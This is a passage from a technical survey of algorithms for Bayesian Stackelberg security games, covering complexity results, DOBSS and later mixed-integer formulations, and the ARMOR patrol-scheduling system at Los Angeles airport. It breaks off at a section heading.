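In a security game the table can be very large, since ten guards can be assigned to 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways. But if each guard can cover any single target and a single attacker hits one target, the programme can use the coverage of each target as its variables instead of the probability of each placement. *Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) uses this approach to show that the optimal commitment can still be computed in polynomial time.

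### The Harsanyi transformation

With several types, the leader can first turn the game into one with a single follower. The Harsanyi transformation, named after the economist John Harsanyi, does this by making each response profile a column of a larger table. The payoffs in each column are averages over the types, weighted by the prior. The two-target game from the first section becomes:

| Type 1's target, type 2's target | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
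|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard at A** | 0, 0 | −2, 0.75 | −6, 0.75 | −8, 1.5 |
| **Guard at B** | −4, 2.5 | −3, 2.25 | −1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

For example, if the guard is at A and the profile is "A, B", only type 2 succeeds. Type 2 has probability 1/4, so the defender gets 1/4 × (−8) = −2 and the combined follower gets 1/4 × 3 = 0.75.

Each type's action affects only its own term in the average, so the combined follower's best column consists of a best response for each type. Paruchuri and colleagues prove that the optimal commitment in the large table is therefore also optimal in the original game. Here the programme for "A, B" gives the same optimum as before, c = 3/4 with a value of −2.25, and the programme for "B, A" has no solution.

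If each of L types has Q actions, the table has Q^L columns, and the leader has to solve one programme for each. The Los Angeles airport game, with eight actions for each of four types, has 8^4 = 4,096 columns. With ten such types, it would have more than a billion. Each programme also compares its column with all the others, so adding a type multiplies both the number of programmes and the number of comparisons in each by Q.

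Paruchuri and colleagues compared this method with their own, DOBSS, on a game in which a security agent patrols two houses in sequence and a robber chooses one house to rob. With two houses and 14 robber types, the older method took about 1,000 seconds to solve the 2^14 = 16,384 programmes, while DOBSS solved the game in less than a tenth of a second. Within 30 minutes, the older method could solve games with at most seven types when there were three houses, and five when there were four.

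### Why many types make the problem NP-hard

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the optimal mixed commitment in a Bayesian game is NP-hard, even if the leader has one type and the follower has only two actions. A method that avoids going through all the profiles could therefore run in polynomial time only if every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, that is, that P is not equal to NP.

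Their proof is a reduction, meaning that it translates a problem already known to be NP-hard, INDEPENDENT-SET, into a commitment game. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. INDEPENDENT-SET is the problem of deciding whether a given graph has s vertices with no edge between any two of them.

In one version of the reduction, the leader has one action per vertex, and the follower has one type per vertex and one per edge. The follower chooses between actions A and B, and the leader gets 1 from A and 0 from B. Let x_g be the probability that the leader plays vertex g.

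| Follower type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Plays A when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex g | s if the leader plays g, otherwise 0 | 1 | x_g ≥ 1/s |
| Edge between g and h | 1 | s if the leader plays g or h, otherwise 0 | x_g + x_h ≤ 1/s |

The vertex types give the leader a reason to put probability at least 1/s on as many vertices as possible. Since the probabilities add up to one, the leader can do this for at most s vertices. The edge types stop the leader from choosing two neighbouring vertices, whose combined probability would be at least 2/s.

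If the graph has n vertices, let each edge type be n times as likely as each vertex type. Losing one edge type then lowers the leader's expected payoff as much as losing all the vertex types. The leader can therefore win over all the edge types and s vertex types if the graph has an independent set of size s, and otherwise its payoff must be lower. A fast method for finding the best commitment could therefore also be used to decide quickly whether the graph has such a set.

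For example, take three vertices in a row, with edges between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, and let s = 2. If the leader plays vertices 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 each, both edge types and two of the vertex types play A. Each edge type has weight 3 and each vertex type has weight 1, so the leader gets (3 + 3 + 2)/9 = 8/9. If it plays vertices 1 and 2 instead, it gets nothing from the edge type between them, and its payoff is 5/9.

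The game in this proof is not a security game, so the proof does not settle whether the problem is also hard for a defender with guards and targets. Li and colleagues showed that it is, even if each attacker type hits only one target and each guard can cover any target. They start from the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values to variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula. In their game, each variable has two targets, one for "true" and one for "false", and the defender has one guard per variable. Guarding a target with certainty rules out the corresponding value. The defender does better against some attacker types when a target is fully covered. Other types attack a target whose loss is disastrous for the defender if the defender guards both targets of one variable, or rules out every value that would satisfy some clause.

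In this construction, the defender loses the same amount from an attack on a given target whether or not it is guarded. Guards matter only because they influence which target each attacker type chooses, so the problem is hard because the defender must steer many types with different payoffs at once.

Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, notes that having several follower types seems to reverse whether the optimal commitment or an equilibrium is harder to compute. In an ordinary two-player game given as a payoff table, the optimal commitment takes polynomial time, while finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which is strong evidence that it takes longer. In Bayesian security games, finding the optimal commitment is NP-hard, but a seemingly fast algorithm finds a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. It is still not known whether this equilibrium can always be computed in polynomial time.

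### Approximation is hard too

The reduction above doesn't show that a nearly optimal commitment is hard to find. If s is at most n/2, the leader can get a favorable response from every edge type by playing all vertices with equal probability. With m edges, this earns at least m/(m + 1) of the best possible payoff, without finding any independent set.

Letchford and colleagues removed the edge types and built the edges into the payoffs of the vertex types. All n vertex types are equally likely. Type g gets n from action A if the leader plays g, and 0 otherwise. It gets 1 from action B, or 1 + n² if the leader plays a neighbour of g. So type g plays A only if the leader plays g with probability at least 1/n. But if the leader also plays a neighbour of g with probability at least 1/n, type g expects at least 1 + n from B, which is more than the maximum of n from A. The types that play A therefore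 form an independent set, and the leader's best payoff is the size of the largest independent set divided by n.

That size is hard to estimate even roughly, so the leader's best payoff is too. Letchford and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader at least 1/L^(1−ε) of the optimal payoff in every game with L follower types, for any constant ε above zero. This holds even when the follower has only two actions and the leader knows the prior and all the payoffs. The leader's own payoffs don't depend on the follower's type. They lie between 0 and 1, because a fraction of the optimum would mean little if payoffs could be negative.

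A simple algorithm guarantees the leader at least 1/L of the optimal payoff, where L is the number of follower types. It computes the best commitment against each type separately, evaluates each one against the whole prior, and keeps the best. At least one type must contribute 1/L or more of the optimal payoff. The commitment computed for that type earns at least as much from it, and the other types can't contribute less than zero.

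The algorithm's result can be much better than its guarantee. In the two-target game, the best coverage of A is 3/4 against type 1 alone and 1/4 against type 2 alone. Against both types, these coverages yield −2.25 and −2.75, so the algorithm picks 3/4, which is optimal.

Letchford and colleagues proved that the problem is harder for a leader who has no prior and maximizes its payoff against the worst type. Even with four follower actions, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which the leader can guarantee a payoff of 1 from games in which it can guarantee only 0. Unless P = NP, therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the optimum.

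Finding the best payoff the leader can guarantee is also NP-hard when the leader knows only bounds on the follower's payoffs, but whether a good approximation exists was left open. If the uncertain payoffs are linked, so that one unknown quantity affects several cells of the payoff table, no approximation is possible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018) proved in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* that the problem with many types is just as hard to approximate when followers break ties against the leader rather than in the leader's favor.

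### Games of practical size

NP-hardness describes how the worst cases grow, so a particular game with a few types may still be easy. If the number of types stays constant, Q^L is a fixed power of Q, and checking every profile takes polynomial time. De Nittis and colleagues show that this holds under either tie rule. Solving the 4,096 programmes for the airport game is a lot of work but feasible.

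The problem is also easier if the leader has few actions. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* bounds the number of profiles with non-empty regions. With one follower and d leader actions, the bound is of order (LQ²)^d, which is polynomial in the number of types when d is constant. In the patrol game with two houses, the agent has only two routes, so its commitments lie on a line. Each robber type switches houses at most once along this line, and 14 switching points divide it into at most 15 intervals, so nearly all of the 16,384 programmes in that test were unnecessary.

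For larger games, Letchford and colleagues regard their negative results as some justification for using methods that take exponential time in the worst case, such as mixed-integer programming. Another option is to restrict the leader to probabilities that are multiples of a fixed fraction, as Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues proposed in 2007 in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries*. This gives schedules that are easy to carry out and avoids the Harsanyi table, but the best such schedule may fall short of the true optimum.

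The number of types can grow quickly when a defender uses them to represent uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose a defender with eight targets faces a single attacker and thinks the attacker's gain from each target could be either of two values. If the values can occur in any combination, the defender needs 2^8 = 256 types to represent this attacker, and the Harsanyi table has 8^256 columns, a number with 232 digits.

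## DOBSS and the mixed-integer programmes that followed it (2008 onward)

Solving a separate linear programme for every response profile is slow, partly because the answer for one profile doesn't rule out any others. Paruchuri and colleagues developed DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), which makes the choice of profile part of the optimization. It finds the commitment and every type's reply with one mixed-integer linear programme (MILP), a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers.

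### Replacing the follower's choice with constraints

The leader's problem is hard to solve directly because it contains a second optimization problem, the follower's. DOBSS replaces the follower's problem with constraints that only a best response can satisfy.

Start with a single follower type and a fixed commitment x. Let the follower play action j with probability q_j. Its best reply solves a linear programme:

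maximize Σ_j q_j Σ_i x_i u(i, j)

subject to Σ_j q_j = 1 and q_j ≥ 0.

Every linear programme has a companion, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual of the follower's programme has one variable, a:

minimize a

subject to a ≥ Σ_i x_i u(i, j) for every action j.

The smallest such a is the follower's best-response payoff. A standard theorem, complementary slackness, connects the two programmes. At the optimum,

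q_j [a − Σ_i x_i u(i, j)] = 0 for every action j.

The bracket is the amount by which action j's payoff falls short of the best response's. The follower can play j with positive probability only if this shortfall is zero. In the two-target game at coverage c = 1/2, type 1 gets 1.5 from attacking A and 0.5 from attacking B, so a = 1.5. The shortfall is 0 at A and 1 at B, so q_B must be zero.

The slackness condition multiplies two unknowns, so it is not linear. But the follower always has a best response that does not randomize, so DOBSS can restrict each q_j to 0 or 1. A pair of linear inequalities then has the same effect:

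0 ≤ a − Σ_i x_i u(i, j) ≤ (1 − q_j) M for every action j,

where M is a large constant. The left inequality makes a at least as large as the payoff from any action. If q_j = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so a must equal the payoff from j, which makes j a best response. If q_j = 0, the right-hand side is M, and the inequality should have no effect.

### How large M has to be

Paruchuri and colleagues ask only that M be large. Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues (2016), in *Novel formulations for general and security Stackelberg games*, worked out the smallest safe value. For action j it is the largest shortfall that j can have against any single leader action:

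M = max_i [max_k u(i, k) − u(i, j)].

In the two-target game, this is 1 for type 1's attack on A and 3 for its attack on B. The values are reversed for type 2, so M = 3 is safe for both types and both targets.

A smaller M can give a wrong answer. Suppose M = 1, type 1 attacks A and type 2 attacks B. Type 1's shortfall at B is 3(1 − c) − c = 3 − 4c, which can't exceed 1, so c must be at least 1/2. Type 2's shortfall at A is 3c − (1 − c) = 4c − 1, so c must be at most 1/2. The programme would then return c = 1/2 and a payoff of −2.5, but the true optimum is −2.25, at c = 3/4.

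Setting M much too large leaves the answer correct but slows the search, as the example below shows. How large M must be depends on the follower's payoffs, so a defender who doesn't know them can't be sure that M is large enough.

### Adding the types

With one type, the leader now maximizes

Σ_i Σ_j v(i, j) x_i q_j

over x, q and a together. This is a quadratic problem, because x_i and q_j are both unknown and the objective multiplies them.

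One could apply it to the Harsanyi table, which has a column for every response profile, but the table grows exponentially with the number of types. Paruchuri and colleagues instead give each type θ its own reply variables q_θj and its own best-response payoff a_θ. The types share only the commitment x. The objective becomes

Σ_θ μ_θ Σ_i Σ_j v_θ(i, j) x_i q_θj,

where μ_θ is the prior probability of type θ. Each type has its own copy of the best-response inequalities.

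This decomposition has the same optimal value as the Harsanyi table. To prove it, Paruchuri and colleagues show that any solution of one problem can be converted into a solution of the other with the same payoff for the leader.

If each type's action is a best response to x, the column made up of these actions is a best response for the combined follower. The leader's payoff in that column is the same as in the decomposed objective.

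If a column is the combined follower's best response, each type's action in it is also a best response for that type. If some type θ could gain g by switching to another action, the column that differs only in θ's action would give the combined follower μ_θ g more, so the original column would not be a best response. This requires μ_θ to be positive, but a type with zero probability does not affect the leader's payoff and can be left out.

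At c = 1/2 in the two-target game, for example, the combined follower gets 1.5 from the column in which type 1 attacks A and type 2 attacks B. Switching type 1 to B would lower that type's payoff by 1 and, because type 1 has probability 3/4, the combined follower's payoff by 0.75.

### The final programme

The last step removes the products. Let z_θij stand for x_i q_θj. For each type, these variables form a grid with one row per leader action and one column per follower action. DOBSS is then the following programme:

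maximize Σ_θ Σ_i Σ_j μ_θ v_θ(i, j) z_θij

subject to

| Constraint | What it does |
|---|---|
| Σ_j q_θj = 1, with each q_θj equal to 0 or 1 | Each type chooses exactly one reply |
| Σ_i Σ_j z_θij = 1, with each z_θij between 0 and 1 | The entries of each type's grid add up to one |
| q_θj ≤ Σ_i z_θij ≤ 1 | The column of the chosen reply adds up to one |
| Σ_j z_θij ≤ 1 | No row adds up to more than one |
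| Σ_j z_θij = Σ_j z_1ij | The leader plays the same mixed strategy against every type |
| 0 ≤ a_θ − Σ_i u_θ(i, j) Σ_h z_θih ≤ (1 − q_θj) M | The chosen reply is a best response |

The best-response payoffs a_θ can be any real numbers. The limit on row sums is redundant, since the entries of the whole grid already add up to one.

These constraints make z_θij behave like the product it replaced. If type θ chooses reply j, column j must sum to one. The whole grid must also sum to one, so all the other columns are zero and column j contains the leader's mixed strategy. The sum of row i is therefore x_i, which is why row sums replace x_i in the best-response constraint.

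Without the constraint that makes the row sums equal across types, the leader could use a different commitment against each type. In the two-target game, it would set c = 3/4 against type 1 and c = 1/4 against type 2, getting payoffs of −1 and −2 and an average of −1.25. No real commitment achieves this average, because the leader has to place the guard before learning which type of attacker has come.

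### Solving the two-target game

For this game, DOBSS has eight z variables, four binary variables and two best-response payoffs. The binary variables allow the four response profiles valued earlier. At the optimum, c = 3/4, the two grids are:

| | Type 1: A | Type 1: B | Type 2: A | Type 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard at A** | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Guard at B** | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Type 1 contributes 3/4 × 1/4 × (−4) = −0.75 to the objective, and type 2 contributes 1/4 × 3/4 × (−8) = −1.5.

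A solver can usually avoid examining every profile by using branch and bound. It first relaxes the programme so that the binary variables can take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem is a linear programme, and its optimal value is an upper bound on the true optimum. The solver then fixes one binary variable at a time, computes a new bound for each case, and discards any case whose bound is below the value of the best complete solution found so far.

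With M = 3, one possible run looks like this:

| Replies fixed so far | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Type 1 attacks A | −1.29 |
| Type 1 attacks B | −5.33 |
| Type 1 attacks A, type 2 attacks B | −2.25 |
| Both attack A | −3 |

The solver can stop there. Every profile in which type 1 attacks B is worth at most −5.33, which is already worse than −2.25.

The first bound is 0 because the relaxation lets each type split its reply between A and B. At c = 1/2, each type can put half its weight on each target, and the grid can match the halves so that every attack hits a guarded target. This is impossible in the real game. If M had been 1,000, the bound in the second row would have been −0.75 instead of −1.29. In a larger game, the solver can discard fewer cases when the bounds are looser like this.

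### Why the output is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium

No constraint specifies how to break ties. At c = 3/4, type 1 is indifferent, so either reply satisfies the best-response constraint. The programme maximizes the leader's payoff over x and q together, so its solution has type 1 reply with A.

The programme therefore maximizes the leader's payoff over commitments and, within each commitment, over the follower's best responses. Bulinski and colleagues define the strong Stackelberg equilibrium by this same double maximum. Ties are broken in the leader's favour because a single objective is maximized over both players' actions. Under the pessimistic rule, the commitment would have to maximize the leader's payoff while the choice among tied replies minimized it, which a single maximization of this form can't do.

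For the same reason, DOBSS often returns a commitment on the border between two best-response regions, such as c = 3/4 here, so a cautious defender would still have to shift the commitment slightly.

### The 2008 experiments

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a patrol game with two to seven houses. The security agent picks an ordered route through two of them, which gives two possible routes for two houses and 42 for seven. The robber picks one house. If that house is not on the route, the robber gains the value of the goods and the agent loses the value it places on them. If the house is on the route, the agent may catch the robber, and is more likely to at the first house than at the second. Robber types differ by random changes to these payoffs.

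The experiment compared DOBSS with three other methods: the older exact method, which solves one linear programme per profile; MIP-Nash, which finds the Bayes-Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader; and ASAP (Agent Security via Approximate Policies), the 2007 heuristic that restricts the leader's probabilities to multiples of a fixed fraction. Paruchuri and colleagues generated 20 random games for each number of houses and types, and stopped any run after 1,800 seconds. They did not count the time needed to build the Harsanyi table, and this exclusion favoured the older exact method and MIP-Nash.

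| Houses | DOBSS with 14 types | ASAP with 14 types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.1 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | under 10 seconds | under 10 seconds |
| 4 | up to 400 seconds | up to 500 seconds |

DOBSS was much faster than the older exact method, but its running time still grew exponentially with the number of types. Almost all games exceeded the time limit when they had five houses and more than 12 types, or seven houses and more than eight types.

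ASAP came closest to DOBSS in speed, taking 1.62 times as long on average in games with five to seven houses. But it often wrongly reported that a game had no feasible solution, even though one always exists because every type has a best response to any commitment. This happened in more than 12.5 per cent of games with five houses, about 18 per cent with six and about 20 per cent with seven. Some of these figures are upper bounds, because they include runs that ended before ASAP had found any solution. The false reports also make ASAP look faster than it was, since those runs can end early.

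If these failures count as a payoff of zero, ASAP lost 0.5 per cent of the optimal payoff with two houses, 9.1 per cent with three and 13.3 per cent with four. MIP-Nash lost nothing with two or three houses, so in those games the best Bayes-Nash equilibrium was as good for the leader as the optimal commitment. With four houses, MIP-Nash lost almost 8 per cent in the games it could solve.

Paruchuri and colleagues also argue that DOBSS solves an exponentially smaller problem than the older method. For the Los Angeles airport game, DOBSS uses 784 × 8 × 4 = 25,088 z variables and 32 binary variables, while the older method solves 4,096 programmes. But each of those programmes needs only 32 comparisons if it compares each type's actions separately, rather than comparing a column of the Harsanyi table with all the others. *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Jain,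 Kiekintveld and Tambe, 2011) describes the older method this way. In the worst case both methods must search all Q^L profiles, so the more durable advantage of DOBSS is that branch and bound can skip most of them.

### Coverage instead of placements

DOBSS accepts any payoff table, but it needs a row for every leader action, and a security game can have trillions of actions. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) introduced ERASER, a programme that greatly reduces the problem's size for security games.

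ERASER uses the four payoffs per target that define a security game, with a separate set for each attacker type. Let c_t be the coverage of target t. Write D_θ(t, c_t) for the defender's expected payoff when type θ attacks t, and A_θ(t, c_t) for the attacker's. Both are linear in c_t. With m guards, each able to cover any single target, the version for several types is:

maximize Σ_θ μ_θ f_θ

subject to

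- f_θ ≤ D_θ(t, c_t) + (1 − q_θt) M for every type and target
- 0 ≤ a_θ − A_θ(t, c_t) ≤ (1 − q_θt) M for every type and target
- Σ_t q_θt = 1, with each q_θt equal to 0 or 1
- Σ_t c_t ≤ m, with each c_t between 0 and 1

The variable f_θ is the defender's payoff against type θ. It cannot exceed the defender's payoff at the target that θ attacks, and M removes this limit for every other target. These constraints avoid products of x and q, so the programme doesn't need the z variables.

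The defender still has to turn the coverage into a schedule. Casorrán and colleagues proved that any coverage satisfying the last line comes from some mixture of at most one more placement than there are targets.

This can fail when guards face other restrictions. Suppose protecting any of three targets costs 2 and the daily budget is 3. The defender can protect only one target a day, so the three coverages can add up to at most 1. But a programme that limits only the average cost will allow coverage of 1/2 at each target, which no schedule can produce, because the average cost is 3 × 1/2 × 2 = 3.

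Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations*, identify a broad class of games in which this problem does not arise. In these games, linear constraints describe exactly the coverages that real schedules can produce. They solve the compact programme and then recover a schedule in polynomial time. Their examples include guards who each protect one or two neighbouring targets, and a defender who protects a tree of connections linking every point in a network.

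Compact programmes also need fewer of the follower's payoffs, but they still need some. With eight targets and four attacker types, the defender must supply 64 attacker payoffs, two for each combination of type and target (one if the target is guarded and one if it is not).

### Branch and bound over types

Compact programmes reduce the number of variables for the leader, but the number of response profiles still grows exponentially with the number of follower types. HBGS (Hierarchical Bayesian solver for General Stackelberg games), an algorithm by Jain and colleagues, first solves smaller games with only some of the types, then uses the results to avoid most of the profiles in the full game.

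If an action is never a best response in a type's small game, no profile that assigns that action to that type is feasible. With five types and ten actions each, ruling out two actions per type reduces the number of profiles from 100,000 to 8^5 = 32,768. The small games also provide upper bounds, because the leader can't get more from a profile than the weighted average of what it could get from each type separately.

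In the two-target game, the best payoffs against type 1 alone are −1 if it attacks A and −6 if it attacks B. Against type 2 alone they are −3 and −2. Weighting them by the prior gives these bounds:

| Type 1, type 2 | Upper bound | What HBGS does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −1.25 | solves it first | −2.25 |
| A, A | −1.5 | solves it, since −1.5 is above −2.25 | −3 |
| B, B | −5 | skips it | |
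| B, A | −5.25 | skips it | |

In a game this small, the extra work of solving the four one-type problems outweighs the saving, but with more types the saving is larger than the extra work. The faster version of HBGS repeatedly halves the set of types until single types remain, then solves the resulting games from the smallest up to the full game. It spent almost 40 per cent of its running time on the smaller games, but was still much faster than a version that went directly from single types to the full game.

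In random games with 30 actions per player and six types, HBGS took 231 seconds on average and DOBSS took about 12,594. With five actions per player, HBGS solved games with 50 types in about 55 minutes, although such games have about 9 × 10^34 profiles. None of the other methods solved a game with more than 20 types within 24 hours.

The bounds also let a defender stop the solver early and still know how far the solution could be from the optimum. Solving a game with 50 actions and six types exactly took 43,727 seconds, but HBGS took 3,131 seconds when Jain and colleagues allowed it to stop within 5 units of the optimum, in games with payoffs of up to 100. The actual loss was below 2 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem that good approximation is hard in the worst case, because HBGS guarantees the quality of each solution it returns but doesn't limit how long it will take to find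 one.

Jain and colleagues combined the same search with a method for scheduling air marshals, whose tours make the set of placements too large to list. This version solved games with 70 flights and five attacker types in less than five hours. Both algorithms need a payoff table for every follower type to decide which actions are feasible and to compute the bounds.

### Tighter relaxations

Another way to skip more profiles is to improve the bounds inside the MILP. Casorrán and colleagues compared the existing formulations in this respect, and published the study in revised form as *A study of general and security Stackelberg game formulations* (2019). Their own formulation replaces the best-response constraint of DOBSS with

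Σ_i [u_θ(i, j) − u_θ(i, k)] z_θij ≥ 0 for every type θ and every pair of actions j and k.

This constraint involves only column j of the type's grid. If the column isn't all zeros, dividing its entries by their sum gives a mixed strategy for the leader, and j must be at least as good as k against that strategy. Multiplying the older inequality by q_θj gives this constraint and eliminates M, because q_θj (1 − q_θj) is zero whenever q_θj is 0 or 1.

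In the two-target game, the relaxation of DOBSS could match half-replies to guarded targets and reach a bound of 0. The new constraint prevents this. If type 1 attacks A in the relaxed problem, the guard can be at A at most three-quarters of the time in that column. The relaxation's value is then exactly −2.25, so the solver finds the optimum without fixing any replies.

The relaxation is always exact with one type, but not always with several. With one type, the solver can therefore drop the whole-number requirement, which fits the earlier result that this problem can be solved in polynomial time. Casorrán and colleagues proved that their formulation never gives a worse bound than DOBSS. DOBSS in turn never gives a worse bound than the D2 formulation, which uses f_θ and M in the same way as ERASER but keeps a separate probability for every placement.

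They also adapted DOBSS and their own formulation to use coverage, and tested both against ERASER on random security games. The table shows the average gap between the first bound and the optimum, and how many of 300 difficult games each formulation solved within 30 minutes. The difficult games had 30 to 70 targets and 6 to 12 attacker types.

| Formulation | Average gap between first bound and optimum | Difficult games solved |
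|---|---|---|
| ERASER | 205% | 45% |
| DOBSS with coverage | 29% | 56% |
| New formulation with coverage | 1.7% | 95% |

A formulation with a tighter bound isn't always faster to solve. The number of variables in the new formulation grows with the square of the number of targets, while ERASER's grows only in proportion to it. ERASER was the fastest on most of the easier games because it could examine many more cases in the same time. The payoffs in these tests were random, so the solution rates may differ for real targets. Both players' payoffs also affect how hard a game is to solve. Games in which a tenth of the payoffs came from a much wider range were easier for all the formulations.

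### Large schedules and repeated rounds

The coverage formulations can't handle the budget example above, where there are some coverages that no schedule can produce. Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game*, studied games of this kind, in which each target has its own protection cost. They returned to D2, which uses placements, and improved it in two ways.

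The first improvement makes M more precise. Suppose the defender's payoff could be at most 2 higher if the attacker hit target s instead of t, and at most 10 higher if it hit target r. The older limit on f_θ for target t uses one constant for both cases, so it adds 10 whenever the attacker hits something other than t. The new one adds 2 if the attacker hits s and 10 if it hits r. In general, it replaces (1 − q_θt) M with a sum that has a separate constant for each alternative target. Only one q equals 1, so only the constant for the attacked target is added. The same replacement works in the attacker's constraint, but it helped more in the defender's.

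The second is branch-and-price, in which the solver starts with a short list of placements and solves the programme for that list. It then looks for a placement that would improve the result, adds it, and solves again. In this game, finding the next placement is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of targets that fits within the budget. Earlier work had used branch-and-price for security games, but Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues believe their experiments were the first to use it with several attacker types.

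The test games had 20 to 40 targets and two, four or six follower types, with a time limit of one hour. The improved formulation solved 98 per cent of them, and standard D2 solved about 90 per cent. On the games solved within the limit, the improved formulation took less than a fifth as long as D2. The optimal commitments never used more placements than there were targets, so a defender would choose among at most 40 daily plans.

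These games have fewer types than some of those that HBGS solved in 2011, which had up to 50. But the results aren't directly comparable, because HBGS reached 50 types with only five actions per player, while the number of possible placements in the budget games grows exponentially with the number of targets.

Albert and colleagues extended the approach in 2025 to a leader who meets the same follower over several rounds. The follower chooses a sequence of replies to maximize its total payoff, and may accept a loss in one round for a gain later. Their programme gives each type a table of binary variables, with a row for every round and a single 1 in each row to mark the action played. A type with n actions over T rounds therefore needs nT binary variables to represent its n^T possible sequences. As in the one-round game, the programme compares the total payoff of the chosen sequence with the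 alternatives, so it must include each type's payoffs.

### What happens without the follower's payoffs

In all these programmes, the follower's payoffs are coefficients in the best-response constraints. Without those constraints, the programme would choose the attacker's action to maximise the defender's payoff. In the two-target game, DOBSS without them would put the guard at A permanently, have both types attack A, and report a payoff of 0. Both types would actually attack B, and the defender would lose 8.

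Making the unknown payoffs into variables doesn't solve the problem either. The programme maximizes the defender's payoff over all its variables, so it sets unknown payoffs to the values best for the defender, just as it breaks ties in the defender's favour. Suppose the defender knows only that type 1's gain from an unguarded B, b, is between 1 and 1.5. Type 1 switches targets at c = 3/(3 + b), and the defender wants this switch to come at the highest possible c, so the programme would set b = 1 and return c = 3/4. If the true gain is 1.5, type 1 attacks B at that coverage, and the defender gets −6 instead of −2.25.

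*Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems*, by DOBSS developers Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, explicitly assumes that the defender knows each adversary's actions and payoffs but not which adversary is active. For a defender with no model of the adversary, it proposes a different method that makes patrols as unpredictable as possible while keeping their expected reward above a chosen minimum. This reward measures how well a patrol does its ordinary work, without reference to an attacker.

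In its simplest form, this method mixes the highest-reward patrol plan with one that picks every move at random. If the first earns 10, the second earns 4, and the defender will accept 7, the method gives each plan a weight of one half. The calculation needs no attacker payoffs, but it can't predict which target an attacker would choose or how much the defender would lose.

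## Los Angeles airport: what the follower's payoffs do and where they came from (2007 onward)

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) began scheduling vehicle checkpoints with ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), software that uses DOBSS to compute a mixed strategy. In November they also began using it to schedule patrols by bomb-sniffing dogs. Since DOBSS needs a payoff table for every attacker type, someone had to estimate how much terrorists and smugglers value each road and terminal.

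### How ARMOR makes a schedule

The police had previously rotated their checkpoints in a cycle, with some random changes. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, found that the old schedules never used the same checkpoint two days in a row, a pattern an attacker could exploit.

ARMOR builds a separate game for every time slot. In the checkpoint version, each defender action is a set of inbound roads, and each attacker type either picks one road or does not attack. The canine version uses terminals instead of roads. According to *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, the police wanted four attacker types. DOBSS solved the canine game with all four types within 80 seconds, while the older method, which solves one linear programme per response profile, could not handle more than two types in 20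 minutes.

ARMOR then draws a schedule from the optimal mixed strategy. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint at a particular time, for instance if they have intelligence about one road. Doing this often would change the mixed strategy from the one DOBSS computed, so ARMOR warns officers when they force an unlikely combination or forbid a very likely one. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues note in *Security Applications* that officers had rarely used the option by late 2009.

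### Experts' estimates of the attacker's payoffs

Jain and colleagues write that the ideal source for the attackers' payoffs would be the attackers themselves. Since that was impossible, they relied on estimates that security experts made from intelligence information.

In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues write that both sides' payoffs depend on how likely a checkpoint is to catch an attacker on a given road, how much damage an attack by that road could do, and how capable the attacker is. Heavy traffic lowers the chance of a catch. If the police catch the attacker, they get a large positive payoff and the attacker a large negative one, and if the attack succeeds, the signs are reversed.

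The experts supplied formulas for calculating the payoffs from conditions such as passenger numbers, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity an attacker would gain. ARMOR stores the results for a wide range of conditions, so officers do not have to enter payoffs when they make a schedule. Outsiders cannot check the attacker's payoffs because the formulas are confidential.

In an illustrative example from the paper by Jain and colleagues, attacking a target gives the attacker 30 and the defender −20 if the target is unguarded, and −10 and 5 if it is guarded. An attacker who gets 0 from staying at home attacks only if 30(1 − c) − 10c is positive, where c is the probability that the target is guarded, so coverage above 3/4 deters it. But Jain and colleagues also note that an attacker may benefit from publicity even if the police catch it. If this publicity were worth 10, the attacker's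 payoff at a guarded target would rise to 0, and no coverage below 100 per cent would deter it. The experts have to estimate the value of the publicity, which they can't calculate from traffic or passenger figures.

The police also have to estimate the prior, which might be a 20 per cent probability of facing a well-funded group and an 80 per cent probability of facing an amateur. When new intelligence arrives, they can add a type, change the probabilities, or raise the attacker's payoff for a target they expect someone to attack. The last option treats a forecast of the attacker's behaviour as information about its preferences. The model calculates the attacker's choice of target, so the police can express a prediction about that choice only indirectly.

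James Butts, the director of the airport police, said in the trade press article *Police behaving predictably* that the system suits any area with "sufficient information on past threats and plots". But Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that researchers have far less data on terrorist attacks than on fraud, because the attacks are much rarer.

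### The air marshals' payoffs

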